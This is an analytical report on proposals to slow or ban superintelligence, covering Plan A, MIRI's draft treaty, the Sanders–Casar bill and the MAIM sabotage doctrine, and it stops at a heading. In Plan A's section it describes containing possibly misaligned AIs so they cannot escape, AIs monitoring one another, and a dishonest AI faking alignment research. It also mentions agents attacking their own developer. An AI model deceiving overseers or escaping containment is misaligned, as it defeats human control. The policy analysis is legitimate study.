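The most detailed proposal for a conditional slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (or Plan A), published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a co-author, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

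In the story, American leaders decide in the late 2020s that AI is getting out of hand, but they fear that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so they propose joint regulation. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie.

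The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, and each government can inspect the other's. The scenario assumes that they can trace 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring equipment takes one or two years to develop. In a July podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that this equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

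Each country still regulates its own companies, but under the plan's "total research transparency" those companies must publish how they design and train their models. Model weights and customers' data stay secret. Companies keep building and selling AI up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

| Period in the scenario | What happens | What has to be true before the next step |
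|---|---|---|
| Until about 2030 | Governments find the chips and move them to monitored sites | Each side can see what nearly all the other's chips are doing |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a rising ceiling | People can keep the models contained, even if some are misaligned |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | The ceiling stays at the level of the best human experts, and AIs work on alignment | Governments are very confident that the AIs are aligned |
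| From about 2040 | Aligned AIs get the final say over a few critical powers, such as launching nuclear weapons | An alignment method will provably work for superintelligence too |

Safety research continues throughout, and most of it happens during the pause in the mid-2030s. The AIs of that period may not be fully aligned, so the plan relies on keeping them from escaping. Their data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned AIs, under tight controls, to see what they can do.

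The first step is to make the AIs honest enough not to fake their research. Vast numbers of them then look for alignment methods that people can understand or even prove correct. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but a billion honest AIs thinking 100 times as fast might need only a few years. This part of the plan is the most speculative, because a dishonest AI could pass for an honest one just when people start to rely on it.

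The two governments decide jointly when to resume, without a neutral official. Both can read the research, so either can object to something it considers dangerous. Each can also destroy the other's newest data centres, through remote kill switches or because the buildings are in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada). A government that thought its rival was about to build something unsafe could therefore stop it. If nobody solves alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

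Even this slowdown would be very disruptive. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and Americans depend on a "citizen's dividend" funded by AI-driven growth. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo adds that even under Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A lets companies keep building data centres while it holds back new methods. If the agreement failed, developers might have ten or even 100 times as much compute as they had when it began. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. Kill switches help only if governments are willing to use them, and a government that had wrongly approved a dangerous system would see no reason to use them.

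Tom Davidson has proposed the reverse, stopping the growth of compute while letting methods improve. New data centres take time to build, so a renewed race would start more slowly. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers Plan A's version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new methods are more likely than larger models to break existing safety techniques, and that extra compute would let developers use safe methods that are less efficient. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, a country that had stopped building data centres might be unable to run it.

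The choice depends largely on how much one trusts governments in a crisis. Davidson's version doesn't require anyone to destroy a trillion-dollar industry at short notice, but it gives hidden projects steadily better methods to use on the chips they already have.

### The secrecy problem

Carlsmith calls permission to resume "green-lighting". Within one country, a company could submit its safety case to a regulator that doesn't build AI. The case may contain trade secrets, but the regulator's staff don't work for competitors and the law forbids them to pass anything on, so the company can get a decision without giving up its secrets.

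Rival countries have no equivalent of a national regulator. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable model and submits its safety case to an international body. To judge the case, the inspectors need to know how the model would work and how its developer would train it. If some of them are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the American government will assume that Beijing will soon have the same information. Any hidden Chinese project could then use it, so each approval would shorten the time the agreement could keep the world safe. China would have the same worry about American inspectors.

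Plan A deals with this by publishing the research, so that inspectors have few secrets left to steal. Openness would also make safety much easier to judge, according to *total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a researcher at METR. When METR assessed the leading companies, it had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question, and the companies could redact their answers. If companies published everything, outside scientists could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at competing companies would have the skill and motive to look.

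The METR researcher concedes that the losses would be large. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead and be unable to take the methods back if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find this very hard to accept, especially in the country that is ahead.

Publication also helps cheats, because hidden programmes can use whatever algorithmic progress is published. The project calculates that a secret programme with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of algorithmic progress suggests a much shorter time. If methods improved tenfold a year, a programme with 1.5% of the leader's compute could match the leader's last model in about 22 months. It would take ten years if methods improved only about 1.5-fold a year. Matching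 a model is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, so the two estimates don't directly conflict, but Plan A clearly has to slow algorithmic progress a great deal.

A trusted third party would let developers keep their secrets. It would need inspectors who understood frontier training and had no loyalty to either side, and each government would suspect the other of trying to recruit them. Secrecy also makes inspection worse. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed, and others raised new considerations as soon as they could join in. One METR employee who tested a company's defences from the inside had to hide his findings from his manager for three weeks. An international inspector would probably work under much stricter secrecy rules.

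An AI could instead examine the safety case on a sealed computer, report only whether it met an agreed standard, and then be erased. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checks but doesn't work out a design. Both governments would have to believe that the AI had no hidden loyalty to the other and could not be fooled, which is close to the alignment problem they were trying to solve. They would also need a standard precise enough to give a yes-or-no answer, and nobody has written one for systems near human level. Such an AI would be more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a training run used only approved methods.

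Governments could also refuse all approvals. Nobody would need to review safety cases, but someone would still have to check that the chips were idle or doing permitted work. Everyone would forgo the benefits of better AI, and the agreement would have to last as long as the danger does.

A mixture seems more realistic for a first agreement than any of these options alone. States could publish safety methods and test results and let inspectors check how much compute each project used, while keeping the most valuable training methods secret. They would know less about each new model than under Plan A, so they should demand a wider margin of safety before approving it.

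### Does a halt need an exit?

Kokotajlo calls a full halt "Plan S" and objects mainly that it would not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before expiring in 2026. An agreement as durable as START would outlast Plan A's timetable, but one like the Iran deal would end at about the time the monitoring equipment was ready.

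One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35–40% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance would be 58–64% over Plan A's ten years and 92–95% over 30 years. The estimate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, it counts against Plan A as well as a long halt.

Plan A's supporters conclude that the world should do as much research each year as it safely can. If the agreement failed after three years, Plan A would have produced three years of work by increasingly capable AIs, whereas a halt would have left researchers with the old models. Kokotajlo adds that a hidden project would eventually overtake everyone else during a halt, but that under Plan A the open projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead of it.

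People who prefer a halt answer that Plan A is too difficult for governments to carry out. "Don't train anything more powerful" is a simple rule, whereas Plan A requires officials in several countries to judge repeatedly whether a new system is safe, and a single wrong approval could be fatal. They also doubt that the extra research is worth the risk, because an AI capable of the hardest parts of alignment research may already be too dangerous to trust, and a weaker one may not help much with them.

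They also worry that if an agreement sets out in advance how development can resume, governments will be tempted to resume early. Carlsmith wants the conditions for resuming to be adjustable, so that regulators can lower their standards if unapproved projects are catching up. That is sensible if such projects exist. But a government impatient to restart could point to a suspected secret project, which its rival could never fully disprove, and the race would resume without anyone breaking the agreement.

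The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Its defenders see no need to specify much more now, because an international body could change the rules later, and people who had studied the problem for another ten years would write better conditions than anyone can today.

States can leave the detailed standard for resuming to a later body, but they should decide at the start which safety research may continue and how each side can examine the other's results. The later body would face the same secrecy problem, and its members would probably trust each other less if they had spent the intervening years suspecting each other of cheating. It would also need evidence to judge, and a halt that banned most experiments on advanced AI would produce little. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt that has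 no serious plan for ending it.

The two camps agree on more than is obvious from their plans. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, and Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable. Both plans begin with finding the chips and putting them under inspection, so governments could start before choosing a plan.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

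American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. The first, in Washington in September, produced the clearest written commitments. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the dialogue will focus on superintelligence.

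CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the incident channel, but it reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Governments can also report only the incidents they know about, and in July even OpenAI was slow to notice an attack by its own agents.

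At the September meeting, Xi called for safeguards and human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The November summit in Shenzhen produced mostly verbal accounts of what was agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

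The promise Bessent described would govern how armies use AI, not what companies build, so a developer could train a superintelligence without either country breaking it. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

Neither government has announced anything that would limit training, restrict research or let one country inspect the other's data centres. They could use the dialogue to negotiate such measures, and the incident channel would give officials some practice in sharing bad news. But Plan A starts with joint control of the chip supply, and just before the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

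## Banning superintelligence by treaty or by law

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the fullest existing draft of an agreement to stop the United States and China from building superintelligence. They offer it as an example for governments to negotiate from. They call many of its numbers guesses and admit that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

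Under a draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone on their territory build it. Since nobody knows exactly when an AI becomes that capable, the treaty would also ban the steps leading up to it. The coalition would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

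### Three kinds of model against the limits

Under the agreement, developers need no permission for training runs that use less than 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, let inspectors see the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

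MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. At half their maximum speed, these chips would perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The table compares such a laboratory with a company, using illustrative figures for the company's models.

| Case | Operations | Result under the draft |
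|---|---|---|
| A university trains a small model on 16 H100s for three days | 4 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
| The university trains a larger model for 30 days | 4 × 10²² | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| A company goes on selling a model it has already trained | 5 × 10²⁵ | Legal, but further training is capped at 10²³ |
| The company trains a new frontier model | 10²⁷ | Illegal |

The company could therefore retrain its existing model only lightly, with 0.2% of the compute originally used to train it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, but would need about four months to finish the new frontier model.

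The limits are strict for small developers too. An American university would need written permission from a Chinese official to use half a million dollars' worth of chips for a month, and a Chinese university would need the same from an American official. Politicians in both countries would probably find this harder to defend than the ban on frontier models.

By 2025, some leading models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used about three times that much. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better methods, which they assumed would cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, if the ban on research failed completely, a 10²⁴ run would match today's 10²⁶ models in about four years. At Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold a year, it would take two.

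### What happens to chips and research

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it under inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to an inspected building and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

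The deadline looks unrealistic even by the drafters' own timetable. They expect authorities to find all sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 1,000 within ten days, but they allow two years for the smallest clusters.

The coalition would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across sites that inspectors do not monitor, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them. A technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do little harm outside AI, but factories use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips, so a ban on improving them would probably affect other electronics.

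People could still use existing chatbots. Researchers could keep developing AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed 10²⁴ operations. A company could build a successor to AlphaFold, but not a more capable general assistant. This would allow many of the narrow tools Aguirre favours.

### Who can veto what

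An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend force.

Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. The idea of such inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even with that rule, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly makes up for the two countries' vetoes by having both run their own intelligence efforts,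 and by letting any member with credible evidence act against a violator before the council has reviewed the case. An accusation by either country against the other could therefore quickly become a confrontation, with no neutral body able to settle it.

The veto also covers changes to the limits. The head of the technical body could alter them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. This makes the limits hard to loosen, as the drafters want, but also hard to tighten. If better methods made 10²⁴ dangerous, either government could refuse to lower the limit. Other members could suggest amendments and would attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote.

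*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is similar but shares power more widely. It has the same training limits but creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and other countries would elect ten more. A simple majority could order an inspection or change the limits, so no government could block either on its own. The other members could therefore outvote the United States and China on a technology in which those two countries lead. That probably makes this version harder for them to sign than the two-power version, though it is fairer to everyone else.

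### Countries that refuse to join

A treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it, so the coalition would have to pressure outsiders to comply. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the coalition. Non-members could still rent computing power, under inspection, in member countries, but the coalition could cut that off too. Members could then impose sanctions and visa bans, and eventually use sabotage or military force.

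A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership in a treaty difficult. It is also outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

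They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

North Korea built nuclear weapons despite years of economic sanctions, but it could mine its own uranium. A country outside the treaty would find it much harder to make its own frontier AI chips if the few companies that supply the chip industry were all in cooperating countries. Sanctions would work less well if the country had already imported many chips, or if better methods made it possible to build superintelligence with only a few.

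### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up benefits from more capable AI, possibly for decades, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Companies could keep earning money from existing models, but investors who had bought in expecting much better ones would lose heavily.

The United States would also give up its lead, which gives China more to gain from signing.

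Inspections could leak secrets, because the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Leaks about new training runs might do only modest damage, since developers could use only approved methods. Inspections of existing data centres are a bigger worry, because companies and armed forces also use those centres for other work.

The drafters also admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who thinks alignment may succeed, but it is weaker on MIRI's own view that nobody could control a superintelligence built soon. On that view, the reason to accept the plan's authoritarian risk is to avoid extinction, and governments should reduce that risk with narrow powers and outside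 oversight.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

A much simpler proposal is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

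The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

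| | Draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Member countries, with pressure on others | People and companies subject to American law |
| New training | Illegal above 10²⁴ | Paused from 10²⁵, then allowed with a charter |
| Ban on superintelligence | Until the danger has passed | Permanent |
| Main enforcer | Member governments, led by the United States and China | A new federal department |
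| Strongest penalty | Military force against a project | Up to 20 years in prison |

Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The announcement compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

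*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would also ban human-level AI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some of today's models. According to Stan, the bill itself has a narrower test, under which a system must outperform people in most domains or tasks.

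The bill also targets what it calls precursors to superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions. Today's models can already deceive people, so unless the department interpreted that criterion narrowly, the bill could ban products that millions of people use. The draft agreement's limits are cruder, but a company can tell in advance whether a training run would break them.

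The bill would also leave other countries free to continue. It would direct the American government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would start at once. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues think an American halt would gain six months. The new department would probably take longer than that to set up, so China might catch up before American work resumed.

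Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

In September, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will expire when that Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may give it a hearing, but Trump would almost certainly veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

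### The Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

Both proposals follow the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with tens of thousands of other people. Sanders had used it to argue for an earlier bill against building new AI data centres (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026).

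The Statement calls for far more than the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter, but does not specify who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists agreed. These omissions made it easier to sign. A supporter of the Statement could consistently oppose the Sanders–Casar bill, because the bill sets no condition for lifting its ban.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. About 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured the fast, lightly regulated development under way at the time. The 64% includes both people who want proof first and people who want a permanent ban. "Proven safe" is also an easy condition to support when the question mentions no downside to it.

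In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence that the public would accept some delay, but the question was about rules, not a ban. Neither poll shows how people would vote on a treaty that brought Chinese inspectors into American data centres or delayed a cure for cancer.

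### Bans that held and bans that failed

Scher and colleagues cite many earlier treaties as evidence that governments have accepted similar terms, but warn that this doesn't prove the terms would work for AI. The historical record gives some hope, but no treaty has been as reliable as their proposed treaty would need to be.

Countries give up a technology more readily when they can do without it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed. This was easier to accept because armies had other weapons they considered more useful. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The Montreal Protocol worked well against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Narrow AI tools could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but not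 the decisive military advantage that some governments hope for.

Agreements on valuable weapons can still last for decades. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and they let each other's inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories. The treaty had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but Japan abandoned the limits in 1936 and was at war with the United States and Britain five years later.

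The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the closest model. It has 191 parties, and historians generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. Four exceptions in half a century is a good result for nuclear weapons, but it would be a disaster for superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

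A treaty banning superintelligence has one advantage over nuclear treaties. A bomb can protect the country that builds it, but a government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own people has no reason to build it. This advantage does not apply to a government that denies the danger.

Bans on research have a weaker record when the knowledge is easy to copy. The United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world. In 1975, by contrast, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They could still do most of their work, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. AI researchers would have to give up much more, and many of their employers would lose their main business.

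A ban that covers only what inspectors can see also shifts work to activities it doesn't cover. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect, and the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. If an AI treaty limited training but not research, developers would similarly put more effort into better methods.

### Could a ban become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement), raised the opposite worry in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He argued that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, but the pause on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty, and many countries still ban human cloning. An AI pause that became a lasting ban would deprive people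 of the technology's benefits indefinitely and might need very strict worldwide enforcement.

Both proposals partly support this worry. The draft agreement has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a higher limit even if most scientists thought it safe. A ruling party that feared mass unemployment or a loss of political control might prefer to keep the ban. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a president could prolong even the temporary pause by understaffing the new department.

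Supporters of a ban reply that governments can lift it later, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a strong argument, although a permanent ban would also do irreversible harm, and lifting a ban would not help people who had died while it was in force. The ability to lift a ban also matters little if governments are unlikely to use it.

Suppose, to be as hard on the ban as possible, that a permanent one would be as bad as extinction. Let x be the risk of building superintelligence now, y the risk after a successful wait, and q the chance that the ban never ends. Ignoring other losses from delay, the ban is still better if

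(1 − q) × (1 − y) > 1 − x.

If waiting would lower the risk from 50% to 10%, the ban is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 44%. If waiting would lower the risk only from 10% to 1%, that chance has to be below 9%. These limits treat a permanent ban as being as bad as extinction. Most people would consider a world without superintelligence much better than extinction, so the acceptable chance should be higher. The objection is therefore most serious for people who think the present danger is fairly small.

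Kokotajlo worries about the opposite of a permanent ban, a halt that collapses too soon. Strong commercial and military demand for AI makes a halt more likely to collapse in its early years, but a ban that survived for a generation would have officials, laws and public habits to sustain it.

Governments could make the ban less likely to become permanent by having it expire after, say, ten years unless members renewed it. Supporters would then have to justify keeping it, but rivals might spend the last years preparing to race as soon as it ended. The draft agreement has no expiry date, which avoids that danger but makes the ban more likely to outlast the reasons for it.

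## Stopping AI projects by sabotage or military force

The draft treaty's last resort is force, if sanctions fail to stop a country from building superintelligence. People often confuse this with sabotage between rival states that have no agreement, or with violence by private individuals against AI companies or researchers. Leading advocates of a ban accept force by states to uphold a treaty but reject private violence. The main proposal for mutual sabotage comes from people who think a voluntary halt is unrealistic.

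### Force to uphold an agreement

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, published in TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky argued that governments should close all large clusters of AI chips and end all large training runs. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and lower the cap as methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. They would also track every chip sold and immediately make multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

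In the same essay, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. The airstrike was meant to enforce an agreement between states, and he did not propose a nuclear strike.

Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, argues that proposing a strictly enforced treaty is not a call for violence, because nobody would use force unless someone broke the treaty. That is a good answer for a country that signed and then cheated, but it is weaker for a country that never signed, which is the case Yudkowsky described.

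The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts more conditions on force. A member could use force if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, members would first try sanctions and other peaceful measures, including an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and spare civilians where practical. The attacker could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

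These conditions would restrain a government that wanted to obey them. But the attacker would judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and the executive council would review the attack only afterwards. The United States and China could each veto any council finding against themselves.

Members would also promise not to retaliate for an attack that met the treaty's conditions. China and the United States would therefore each be agreeing in advance to tolerate such an attack by the other on its data centres. It is hard to believe either would keep this promise. Force is a more credible threat when both powers act together against a smaller country.

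Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken, but they state theirs openly, partly to deter governments that wrongly see superintelligence as a prize. MIRI adds that frightened states might attack one another even without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would give them an alternative to force.

### Why advocates of a ban reject private violence

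Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a law against the danger from superintelligence. He distinguishes lawful from unlawful force and argues that attacks on AI companies would not stop AI progress.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* explains why such attacks would defeat their own purpose. Safety advocates can compete with companies and governments in research and argument, but would quickly lose a physical fight. AI development also involves thousands of researchers on several continents, so attacks on individuals would probably move people and money to better-protected projects.

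Those projects would also have a good excuse for secrecy, which would make them harder to inspect. And a worldwide ban needs the cooperation of governments, which are unlikely to negotiate one on behalf of a movement they regard as terrorist.

Some readers disputed part of this in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. One argued that studies of violent protest fail to account for the intimidation of critics by successful violent groups, and that journals are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Another asked whether Hamas's violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. Even if intimidation sometimes wins a local dispute, it could not get the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres.

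After violence in April 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that in 2015 Altman himself had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Advocates of a ban have to describe the danger to make their case, but they can say clearly that it does not justify private attacks.

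### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most developed case for sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

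Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that left its rivals defenceless, and that its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects them to succeed has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

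Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage
2. Covert sabotage
3. Overt cyberattacks
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Starting near the bottom of the escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the ladder beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The resulting standoff would postpone superintelligence while governments worked out a more stable arrangement.

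For the threat to work, both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack. Each must be able to see the other's projects and act in time, the sabotage must succeed, and retaliation must stay limited. Critics have questioned all these conditions.

### What would provoke an attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is about as late as anyone could act, and that a state could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a company could get close to the line just by improving its products.

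Events in 2026 support this objection. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose quickly, and it is unclear what share should have prompted a Chinese government to attack. Even METR, which had access to internal evidence, disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also keep discussing which projects worry them, and if that fails, a small act of sabotage shows that they are serious.

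Deterrence can work without an exact threshold, but this is easier with attacks on power grids, because countries do not normally come a little closer to destroying each other's grids every month. AI companies move towards automated research as part of their ordinary business, so a rival would have to decide when normal progress had become intolerable.

### Seeing the danger in time

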